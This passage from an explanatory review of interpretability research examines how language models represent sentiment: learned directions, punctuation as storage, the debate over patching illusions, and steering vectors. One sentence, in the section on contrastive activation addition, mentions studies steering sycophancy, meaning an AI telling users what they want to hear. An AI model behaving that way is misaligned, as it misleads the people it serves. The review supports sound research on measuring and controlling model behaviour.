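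This check provides little evidence about the detour, because the flip rate would be the same whether a change at the two sentiment words reached the answer directly or through "movie". The evidence for the detour comes from the path patching and from a separate patching run in which the output of attention layers mattered only at the second "movie".

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which Tigges and colleagues barely studied. They found a few MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that write strongly along the sentiment direction and respond to recognisable phrases. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another to "but" after "not bad". They traced the "hesitate" neuron's response partly to a layer 1 attention head that attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Neurons like this could help explain how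 a negated word's sentiment score changes sign between layers, though the researchers call the examples anecdotal.

### Two characters and a party

The model must track two conflicting opinions in the ToyMoodStory task, compared with one in a film review. In one story, Carl hates parties and avoids them, but "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible." Both men then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt stops after "Jack feels very". The measure is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous", with the sign reversed if the final sentence is about the character who hates parties. Every story contains the same amounts of pleasant and unpleasant words, so a running total of them would not predict the answer.

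In Pythia-2.8b, the heads with the largest effect on the answer attend mostly to the second "Jack" or to "feels". Earlier heads gather information at those two words, and they attend most to the comma after "Jack loves parties". The sentiment goes from the phrase to its comma, then to the repeated name or "feels", and then to the answer. Tigges and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the heads in the middle of this chain relied "partially" on the comma, but changed this to "primarily" in the revised version. They did not fully work out how the sentiment gets into the comma.

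To compare the comma with the phrase, they had to patch each without letting the other compensate. Leaving out a final matrix, the output of an attention head at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where the value vector $v_j$ is what the head can copy from position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight it gives that position. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5 to "loves" and 0.5 to the comma, and both have a value of 2. Its output is 2. Patching the comma's value to -2 lowers the output to 0. But if the patch also caused the head to move all its weight to "loves", the output would stay at 2 and the comma would look useless.

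Freezing attention means keeping every attention weight $A_{ij}$ from the original run, so that the model applies the original weights to the patched values. When the researchers patched the phrases, they also froze the values at the punctuation, because the comma's state in later layers depends on the words before it. With attention frozen, the experiment misses any influence that sentiment has on which positions the heads attend to.

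Patching the phrases reduced the logit difference by 38%, patching the punctuation reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced it by 75%. According to the preprint, the punctuation patch covered only the two commas. The revised version reports the same result for a patch covering two commas and two periods, so the commas alone may not account for the 37% reduction.

The revised version repeats the experiment on other models. These figures must be changes expressed as plain percentages of the original logit difference, since -181% would otherwise be an implausibly large reversal. On that scale, -100% reduces the logit difference to zero, and -200% reverses its sign at the original size.

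| Model | Phrases only | Commas and periods only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | -38% | -37% | -75% |
| Pythia-6.9b | -46% | -68% | -152% |
| Mistral-7b | -16% | -100% | -155% |
| Gemma-2b | -68% | -42% | -152% |
| Gemma-7b | -42% | -52% | -120% |
| Qwen-1.8b | -71% | -72% | -181% |
| Qwen-7b | -32% | -36% | -145% |

Punctuation matters in all seven models, but the effect splits evenly between the two sources only in Pythia-2.8b. In the others, the two separate effects add up to less than the joint effect, and in Qwen-7b to less than half of it. Some of the difference may come from words after the comma, such as "joins" and "avoids", if the joint patch included them. Patching one source may also have little effect while the other still supports the original answer. Pythia-2.8b also stands out because it still favours the original mood on average even with both sources patched,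 so some of what determines its answer must lie outside the patched values.

### More text between the opinion and the question

Next, Tigges and colleagues shortened each character's introduction to a sentence like "John loves parties." and inserted irrelevant text after it, such as a description of John's red hat. They patched either the words or the period after them, then divided the period's effect by the words' effect.

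| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of periods divided by effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, changing the period has a 15% larger effect than changing the words that express the preference. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this kind of storage may matter more as models process longer texts, and describe the result as a first step.

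If the original words were harder for heads to use from further away, the ratio would rise even though the period carried no more than before. Four lengths of filler, the longest about one sentence, are also little evidence for predictions about texts of many thousands of tokens.

### Removing sentiment at commas in real reviews

The test on ordinary prose used SST reviews with "Review Sentiment:" added at the end. It included only reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, with its answer among its ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy before any intervention was therefore 100%. The researchers then ablated the direction they had found with DAS by replacing each state's projection onto it with the average projection.

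| What they ablated, in every layer | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | -71% | 62% |
| Random directions, all tokens | Less than 1% | Over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | -18% | 82% |
| Whole state, commas only | -17% | 81% |

The 2023 preprint reports these accuracies in its abstract as losses relative to chance, which it puts at 50%:

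$$\frac{100-62}{100-50} = 76\%, \qquad \frac{100-82}{100-50} = 36\%.$$

It says "nearly half" of the 76% is due to the commas, which is right, since 18 of the 38 points lost is 47%. The revised abstract gives the plain accuracies instead.

Measured by logit difference, the commas' share is much smaller, at 18 out of 71, or a quarter. The two measures differ because accuracy changes only when a logit difference changes sign. If the ablation had shrunk every review's logit difference by 18%, no answer would have changed. The effect must therefore have varied a great deal between reviews, or pushed many of them towards the same answer. A push towards the negative answer, for example, would flip weak positive cases and strengthen negative ones.

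The last row of the table is the best evidence for the sentiment direction. Replacing the entire state at every comma with the average comma state removes everything specific to that review, yet it does about as much damage as removing the sentiment direction alone. So almost everything the model uses from the commas for this task seems to lie along that direction, unless the two ablations happened to affect different reviews.

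The selection of reviews makes the numbers harder to interpret. Like the SST phrases used for patching, the selected reviews may include lucky guesses that are easy to overturn, and random directions are again too weak a control to rule this out. The 50% baseline also assumes that the selected reviews are evenly balanced. If 60% of them were positive, a model that always answered "positive" would score 60%, and the drop to 62% would be a loss of 95% of the above-chance accuracy. Separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews would settle the baseline question.

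The direction itself is another source of uncertainty. DAS learned it from template adjectives, so it may miss some of the sentiment in real reviews, and 29% of the logit difference remains after the direction is removed from every token. Du and colleagues found finer differences beyond a shared sentiment direction, and cite earlier evidence that a concept's vector can vary with the data and with how a probe is trained. Because DAS learns from the model's answers, removing its direction may also cause damage unrelated to sentiment.

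The random directions control for the choice of direction but not the choice of token. A further control would remove the sentiment direction at other neutral tokens about as frequent as commas, such as "the". If accuracy fell as much as it does with commas, the model would be storing sentiment at many positions, of which commas are only some.

### Punctuation in newer models

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) give a reason to want that control in *LLM-Microscope*. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's states in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, while nouns gave some of the worst. Like a probe, the decoder shows what the states contain, not what the model uses. The researchers also deleted punctuation from the prompts of four models, which lowered scores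 by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which scatters facts through a long text. But deleting a comma also makes a sentence harder to parse, so part of the loss could be unrelated to the information stored at punctuation tokens.

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that probes on Llama models detect sentiment better from the maximum, minimum and mean of the states across tokens than from the last token's state alone. This is consistent with useful sentiment information remaining at earlier positions, but it doesn't show which positions hold that information or whether the model uses it.

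A stored summary can probably also contain more than a score. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited a language model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" applied to the lawyer. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the party story, the model has to track who loves parties and how strongly, and a state with this kind of structure could hold both.

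The closest causal test of punctuation uses logic problems instead of sentiment. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They set the states at periods and question marks to zero to test whether the model needs them, then separately set all the other states to zero to test whether those marks are enough. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of the DeepSeek model's 24, and none of the Gemma model's.

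Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark. It is the last token in the example prompt, where one would expect the model to gather information for its answer, so it is a poor parallel to a comma in the middle of a review. The periods are a better parallel, and in layers 0 to 4 they were necessary but not sufficient.

Chauhan and colleagues also copied the state at the first period from one prompt into another, then asked about the fact that came before that period in the source prompt. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the copied period rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was very small in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the peak coincided with a drop in the effect of copying the rest of the first sentence, as expected if the sentence's content had moved to the period by then.

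They suggest that Gemma may differ because it has the longest context window of the three, or because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model. The first explanation conflicts with Tigges and colleagues' prediction that storage at punctuation matters more in longer contexts. The Gemma models tested on the party stories did depend on punctuation, so the difference may also come from the task, the fine-tuning or the use of zeros.

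## Whether a learned direction shows the model's own effect

In the patching test on template reviews, the direction that Tigges and colleagues found with DAS scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b. Copying the model's whole state would have scored exactly 100%, even though the whole state includes whatever lies along the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz open their preprint with this puzzle. The published text describes patching at the adjective and the verb, but the released script behind the table patches every position of a layer. Copying the full states at all those positions has the same effect as switching the review itself, and the scale defines that effect as 100%.

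If the score measures what the model computes, one number per token contributes more to the answer than all 2,048 numbers together. Otherwise, some of the effect comes from how the researchers found the direction, and a high score is weaker evidence than it seems about where the model represents sentiment.

### A part the output ignores and a part the input never changes

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already shown how a patch can change an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. They call a direction disconnected if the state's value along it differs between the two texts but has no effect on the output. A dormant direction has the same value on both texts, but moving the state along it would change the output. Patching along either one does nothing, because the output ignores the disconnected direction and there is no difference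 to copy along the dormant one.

Patching along a direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant directions does have an effect. The texts project differently onto this direction because of its disconnected part. The patch adds that difference along the whole direction, so it also moves the state along the dormant part.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the dot product of that state with $(0, 2, 1)$, which is $x$. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ produces the state (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for the source input, even though the patch leaves the third coordinate unchanged.

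A direction learned inside an MLP can lie partly in dimensions that have no effect on the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. This multiplication discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a task about names. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction for the position, once inside this MLP and once in the residual stream after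 layer 8. A successful patch makes the model answer "John".

| What they patched, at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | -8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

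Copying the whole MLP state pushes the answer slightly the wrong way, while copying only one direction of it removes almost half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminates most of this effect, even though that part has no effect when patched alone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also be described as two real pathways in the MLP that normally cancel, but they find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain pathways that cancel this exactly.

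They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. A direction there is disconnected only if every later layer ignores it, and further experiments convinced them that their residual direction was faithful to the model's computation. The sentiment directions of Tigges and colleagues also lie in the residual stream, so they are probably less prone to the problem too. But the residual direction in those experiments had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%, which the illusion doesn't explain.

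### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part and patches again, also rejects directions that are clearly correct.

They apply the test to the third coordinate of the small network, which carries the signal. The vector (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, -0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, patching along the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so by this test the correct direction counts as an illusion.

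However, the 20% figure depends on leaving the vector unscaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but directional patching requires a length of one. Once rescaled, the vector gives the full effect and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales, and claim that this would make the loss even larger, but rescaling makes it smaller.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network either. The illusory direction still passes, because the network has only one output number, so removing the disconnected part from any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the small network's coordinates would make the illusory direction the faithful one. The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but it can't determine which directions should be called illusory. The test is more informative in the MLP,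 whose output has 768 numbers.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They reproduced the main flip rates, about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, and interpreted the 4% as a failure to find anything relevant in the MLP. They warn that the logit difference can drop by a large percentage when nothing changes in practice. If there are only two possible names and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same.

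That example doesn't fit the experiment very well. The average logit difference in the names task is about 3.5, so a 46.7% drop is a substantial shift of roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with this effect would reliably flip the answer.

The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer and probably wouldn't work on any other fact. This objection doesn't apply to the sentiment direction, which Tigges and colleagues tested on adjectives they hadn't used for training.

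The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. States vary in many directions that later components ignore, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a good direction should exclude them. Even if a patch were shown to activate an unused pathway, they would call this "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That view is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network can be made to do. But claiming that the model uses a direction when it processes a review requires evidence about what happens without intervention. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.

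### How a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz set aside the question of whether such effects are illusions and ask when a patch along one direction moves the answer further than a whole-state patch at the same place. Let $\Delta$ be the source state minus the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference, the vector that gives its rate of change for each entry of the state. For a small change $v$ in the state, the answer changes by about $w \cdot v$. A directional patch along a unit vector $d$ adds $d\,(d \cdot \Delta)$, so its effect is

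$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Now take a full set of perpendicular unit vectors $d_1, \ldots, d_n$. Their patches add up to $\Delta$, and therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} e(d_j) \approx w \cdot \Delta,$$

which is the effect of the whole-state patch. The approximation is first order, meaning that it treats the rest of the network as linear near these states. If the effect of one direction is larger than the total, the effects of the others must add up to a negative number.

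In their two-dimensional example, the input changes the state by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The table gives the effect of patching along a single direction, by that direction's angle from $\Delta$.

| Direction | Change in the state | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, along $\Delta$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 22.5°, halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
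| 45°, along $w$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 90° | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 112.5°, perpendicular to the second row | (0.146, -0.354) | -0.207 |

The best direction moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change. The perpendicular direction moves it back by the same amount, so the two patches together give (1, 0) again. The extra 0.207 therefore comes from moving the model to a state that neither text would produce. It doesn't come from isolating sentiment more cleanly, because $\Delta$ is already the concept's direction in this example.

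If the gradient is $(0, 1)$ instead, a whole-state patch has no effect, but a patch along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 0.5. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, as in the illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz mention a nearly perpendicular case in which moral framing can be read from a model's states but has no measurable effect on its verdicts.

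When all the pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the state. At 45° this gives the 1.207 of the example, and at 80° it gives 3.38. In trained models, the angle at the last state before the output is usually large. Its median was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, excluding one model that caps its logits. The states after a good and a bad review differ in many ways that have little bearing on the choice between "great" and "terrible". A direction that leans towards the gradient turns some of those differences into movement that changes the choice.

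This also weakens the case that the residual stream is a safe place to learn a direction. When the measure is the difference between two logits, nearly every direction in the last state is disconnected from that measure, even if it affects the logits of other words.

### Why training selects such directions

DAS has to find one direction for many pairs. To first order, the average effect of a direction is $d^{\top} M d$, with

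$$M = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\Delta^{\top} + \Delta w^{\top}\bigr].$$

The sum of the eigenvalues of $M$ is the effect of the whole-state patch, averaged over the pairs, and the largest eigenvalue is the greatest average effect that any one direction can have. The network and the texts determine both values, and training affects only which direction is used.

An objective that always rewards a larger effect leads to the direction with the largest eigenvalue. The sentiment DAS of Tigges and colleagues has such an objective, because it maximises a logit difference. The more common choice is cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the source text's answer. The gain from raising that probability shrinks as it nears 100%, but switching the full input rarely brings it that high, so training can still lower the loss by producing a larger effect than the full switch does. A difference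 of means is calculated without the answer, so nothing in the calculation favours the gradient.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than the full switch in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of task and model in which some direction could exceed it. Its effect was typically 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the full switch, depending on the model. The ratio was higher for sentiment than for most tasks, with a median of 3.35 on the sentiment templates and 3.78 on SST, compared with 2.34 overall.

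They then trained again from the same random directions, changing only the objective, which now penalised the squared distance between each patch's effect and the effect of the full switch. The resulting directions typically had effects within 3.0% of the full switch's. On the sentiment templates, which had fewer training steps, the gap was 8.4% after one pass through the data and 4.4% after ten.

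The surplus might arise because the two texts differ in a second respect that pulls the answer back. The whole-state patch would copy that difference too, and DAS would be right to leave it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on grammar tasks in which the original pairs changed a noun as well as its number. The surplus was about as large with pairs that changed only the number. They report no equivalent check for sentiment, which would be hard to design because "great" and "terrible" always differ in more than valence. The result for the squared-error objective suggests that such differences are not the main cause, but they could still account for part of the surplus on sentiment.

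### The same review, patched in two ways

In the preprint's running example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the positive movie review uses the adjective "sweet" and the verb "cherished", and the negative one uses "vile" and "hated". The effects are averages over 100 test pairs, measured relative to the effect of switching the whole input.

At "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state has an effect of 0.09, so the answer depends very little on what remains at the verb by this point. Patching along the DAS direction at the same place has an effect of 0.86. A researcher who saw only the second number would conclude that the model still relied heavily on the verb. At the last state before the output, the whole-state patch has an effect of exactly 1, and the DAS patch has an effect of 2.98.

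The two surpluses have different causes. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention, the effect at "cherished" fell from 0.86 to 0.09, but the effect at the last state didn't change. At the verb, the DAS patch mainly makes later heads at the last word attend more to the verb, and the whole-state patch doesn't do this. No attention follows the last state, so its surplus comes directly from the geometry described above.

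The effect also differed between the two kinds of swap, which the average of 0.86 does not show. In the first of the three training runs, the patch at the verb had an effect of only 0.03 on the 50 pairs in which it copied a positive review's value into a negative review. Nearly all of the effect came from the reverse swap. A direction that represented sentiment evenly should work for both kinds of swap.

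Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how common such gaps are by comparing the two patches at 18,221 places in six small models, where a place is one part of a sentence at one layer. The cross-entropy DAS patch had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of these places. The typical gap was a modest 0.14 of the full switch, and a smaller proportion of places had a gap on sentiment than on grammar. In the movie review, 45 of the 49 places had a significant gap.

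Patching one word at a time could understate the whole state's effect, since the model may need both the adjective and the verb. So they also measured how much a place adds when one other part of the sentence is patched too, and used the larger result. At "cherished", this raises the whole-state effect only from 0.09 to 0.10. Across all six models combined, DAS still had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 15,998 places.

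The difference of means is also a single direction, but it behaves quite differently. Outside the names task, where the two classes of text don't correspond to fixed answers, its summed effect was 0.88 times that of the whole state. The average gradient, used as a direction, gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between the two gave 2.11 times without any training. This is good evidence for the geometric account, because combining two directions that have no surplus produced one.

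Inside the network, training with the full switch as the target of the squared error still favours a direction with too large an effect, because the full switch at a place like "cherished" is far more than the state there normally contributes. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the whole-state effect at each place as the target, most of the excess disappeared.

The choice of objective also affects comparisons between methods, because a ranking by effect size favours a method trained for effect size. CausalGym, a benchmark with 29 grammar tasks, ranks methods this way, and DAS, which is trained for effect size, scores highest. Its published scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this in five small Pythia models, the difference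 of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98. DAS still had the highest score on all 19 tasks.

### The 2023 direction on seven models

Given these results, the 109.8% looks like another case of surplus. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the sentiment paper's code on seven models, training each direction from three random starts. As in that paper, the score is the best result over all layers. The bands in the table are 95% intervals that account for this choice of layer.

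| Model | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.2% | 62.1 to 102.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 109.9% | 80.6 to 132.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 198.8% | 91.9 to 271.0 |
| Pythia-1b | 84.1% | 56.3 to 108.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 114.7% | 85.0 to 137.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124.9% | 81.8 to 160.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0% | 69.5 to 87.3 |

The band for Pythia-1.4b contains both 100% and the published 109.8%, so the re-run gives no good reason to believe that the direction reliably exceeds the whole state in that model. It doesn't rule out a surplus either, because the band includes surpluses of more than a third. With only 22 to 28 test prompts per model, the re-run could detect a surplus only if it were very large. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the whole band lies below 100%.

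Pythia-410m is the most likely exception. Its score is nearly twice the whole-state effect, and its band includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts. Without the correction, the band runs from 104.8% to 262.3%. Tanyel and Ayvaz disclose that they chose this kind of band after seeing the first training run for this model and for Pythia-160m. The other two runs for Pythia-410m aren't an independent check, since all three scores lie between 198.5% and 199.0%. A new set of prompts would be a better test.

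The score is also harder to interpret because the code trains the direction by patching at the adjective alone, while the published score comes from patching at every position. Training therefore never optimised the published score. The reward for larger effects, which explains the surplus elsewhere, can explain a score above 100% here only indirectly, if a direction whose effect is too large at the adjective also has too large an effect when patched at every position.

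The re-run also shows that 100% is the wrong reference for some patches. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the whole state at only the adjective and the verb, without any learning, the effect reached 121.7% in Pythia-410m and stayed at or below 100% in the other six models. This patch gives the model a mixture of two reviews, which can move the answer more than a complete switch does. A learned direction patched at two words should therefore be compared with the whole state patched at the same two words.

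### What to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone or with one other part of the sentence, and give an interval for it.
2. Divide the learned effect by this effect. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the surplus to the choice of direction, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
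3. If the whole state has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. This check needs no training and at most five patched runs per test pair at each place. The table shows their results for the movie review and for one place in another template, which ends at the word "very" as a speaker says how they feel when they hear a doctor say "vaccination".

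| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | None | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor) | 0.49 | About 0 | None | 0.43 |

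At "sweet" in layer 8, the learned direction has about the same effect as copying the whole state, so it passes the check. At "very" in the doctor template, the direction moves the answer halfway to its opposite, even though copying the whole state there has no measurable effect. Most such effects are much smaller. In the six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz counted 4,300 places where only the learned direction had a reliable effect, and the median effect was 0.04.

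The check measures how much of a direction's effect goes beyond what the whole state produces, and researchers still need other evidence about what the direction represents. In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Their validated direction in the names task has a ratio above one, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a direction is wrong.

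Flip rates are a poor substitute for this comparison because a surplus shows up in them only where the whole-state patch fails to flip some pairs.

### Which sentiment results the critique affects

The results for the difference of means are the most reliable. Patching along that direction shifted the model's answers on both the templates and SST, without any tuning on those answers. This is evidence that part of what the model uses to judge sentiment lies along that direction, so the case for a sentiment direction doesn't depend on the 109.8% figure.

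The advantage of DAS over the difference of means on SST is harder to interpret. DAS may have found part of the model's sentiment signal that the other method missed, but its direction may also lean towards the gradient, and the score doesn't distinguish these explanations. Success on new texts doesn't rule out a lean towards the gradient. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions on the movie template and tested them on other sentiment templates, the median effect fell to 0.83 of the full switch, but the effect still exceeded the full switch in 54 of 121 cases.

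In the comma experiment of Tigges and colleagues, removing the DAS direction at the commas did about as much damage as removing the whole state there. There is thus no sign that the direction has a large surplus effect over the whole state, although this was an ablation and not a swap between two texts. The ablation at all tokens reduced accuracy far more, but it has no comparison with the whole state.

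Tanyel and Ayvaz note several limits to their conclusions. The first-order account works well at the last state but only partly inside the network, where training sometimes exceeds the predicted maximum. They tested no models trained to follow instructions, and they didn't measure ablation or steering. Their theory suggests that swaps along a difference of means, a common source of steering vectors, should show little surplus. But a steering experiment has no source text, so there is no whole-state patch to compare it with.

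## Steering generated text with sentiment vectors

To steer a model, a researcher adds the same vector to its states while it writes, then scores the sentiment of the finished text. At the chosen layer, each state $h$ becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\bigr).$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the states from the positive and negative texts of contrast pair $i$, so $v$ is a difference of means. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ should make the text more negative. If it does, the model's output is sensitive to movement along $v$.

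A directional patch sets the state's projection to that of the source text, whereas steering moves every state by the same amount. In the invented model from the first section, adding (-6, 0) moves the state of the "great" text close to that of the "terrible" text. The same addition moves the "terrible" text's state from (-3, 2) to (-9, 2), which neither text produces without steering, and raises its logit difference from 4 to 10. A patch from another negative review would have left that state roughly unchanged.

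Scoring whole texts also mixes the vector's direct effect with the effect of earlier words that the vector made more likely, because the model conditions on its own output. If the vector makes "awful" more likely as the third word, the model continues from "awful" and may stay negative without further steering. OpenAI's samples with the sentiment neuron held fixed had the same problem. A patching test avoids it by comparing logits at a single token.

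### From one sentence to many pairs

Subramani, Suresh and Peters introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They used gradient descent to find a vector that makes GPT-2 write one chosen sentence when added to its states. The reconstructions scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. They then changed the sentiment of Yelp reviews by doing arithmetic on these vectors, and reported results comparable to those of systems built for that task. These results show how much an added vector can control GPT-2's output, but they are weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents sentiment, because the search optimised each vector for its effect on the output, much as DAS does.

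Turner and colleagues (2023) dropped the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference between the model's internal states as the steering vector. In a revised version of their paper, they claim the best results up to that time at turning negative text positive, with models that include LLaMA-3. A single pair is quick to make, but the vector contains every difference between the two words, including those unrelated to sentiment.

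Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs, as in the formula above. Panickssery and colleagues (also cited as Rimsky et al.) developed it for Llama 2 in 2024. Each pair consists of one question with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For honesty, the question could be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one. CAA records the model's states at the answer token. The researchers tested it on behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not on sentiment. Much of the later evidence on when steering works comes from this kind of multiple-choice question, so it applies to sentiment only indirectly.

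### GPT-2 down to a coefficient of -17

Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 small with the sentiment direction they had learned from template adjectives. They gave it a very positive prompt that opens with "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it" and breaks off where the next adjective should come. While the model continued the text, they added a multiple of the direction to the states in the first layer, and GPT-4 labelled the continuations as positive, neutral or negative. The continuations became gradually more negative as the coefficient fell, and were extremely negative at -17.

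This is a harder test than OpenAI's samples from the sentiment neuron, because the vector has to overcome the praise already in the prompt. The gradual change also suggests that the vector does not work only by breaking the model. If it did, one might expect the text to stay positive up to some strength and then collapse. Tigges and colleagues claim only that steering did not completely destroy the text's coherence, and they do not measure it.

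All the continuations start from one prompt, so the experiment can't show how often steering would work on other prompts. It is also hard to judge whether a coefficient of -17 is large. Because the direction has length one, the coefficient is a distance in the model's state space, but the paper doesn't compare it with the usual distance between positive and negative words along that direction. If "great" and "terrible" were 15 units apart, -17 would shift the state only slightly more than a patch does, but if they were 3 units apart, it would move the state far outside its normal range. Steering with a random direction at the same strength would have been a useful control.

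### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that steering often has the opposite of its intended effect, and that some vectors may work only because of accidental features of the prompt template.

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering vectors are unreliable. He computed CAA vectors for 36 sets of questions about a chat assistant's behaviour and personality, using 250 pairs for each, and added them to layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat at a strength of 1. On 500 new questions per set, he measured how steering changed the difference in logits between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it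 for about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

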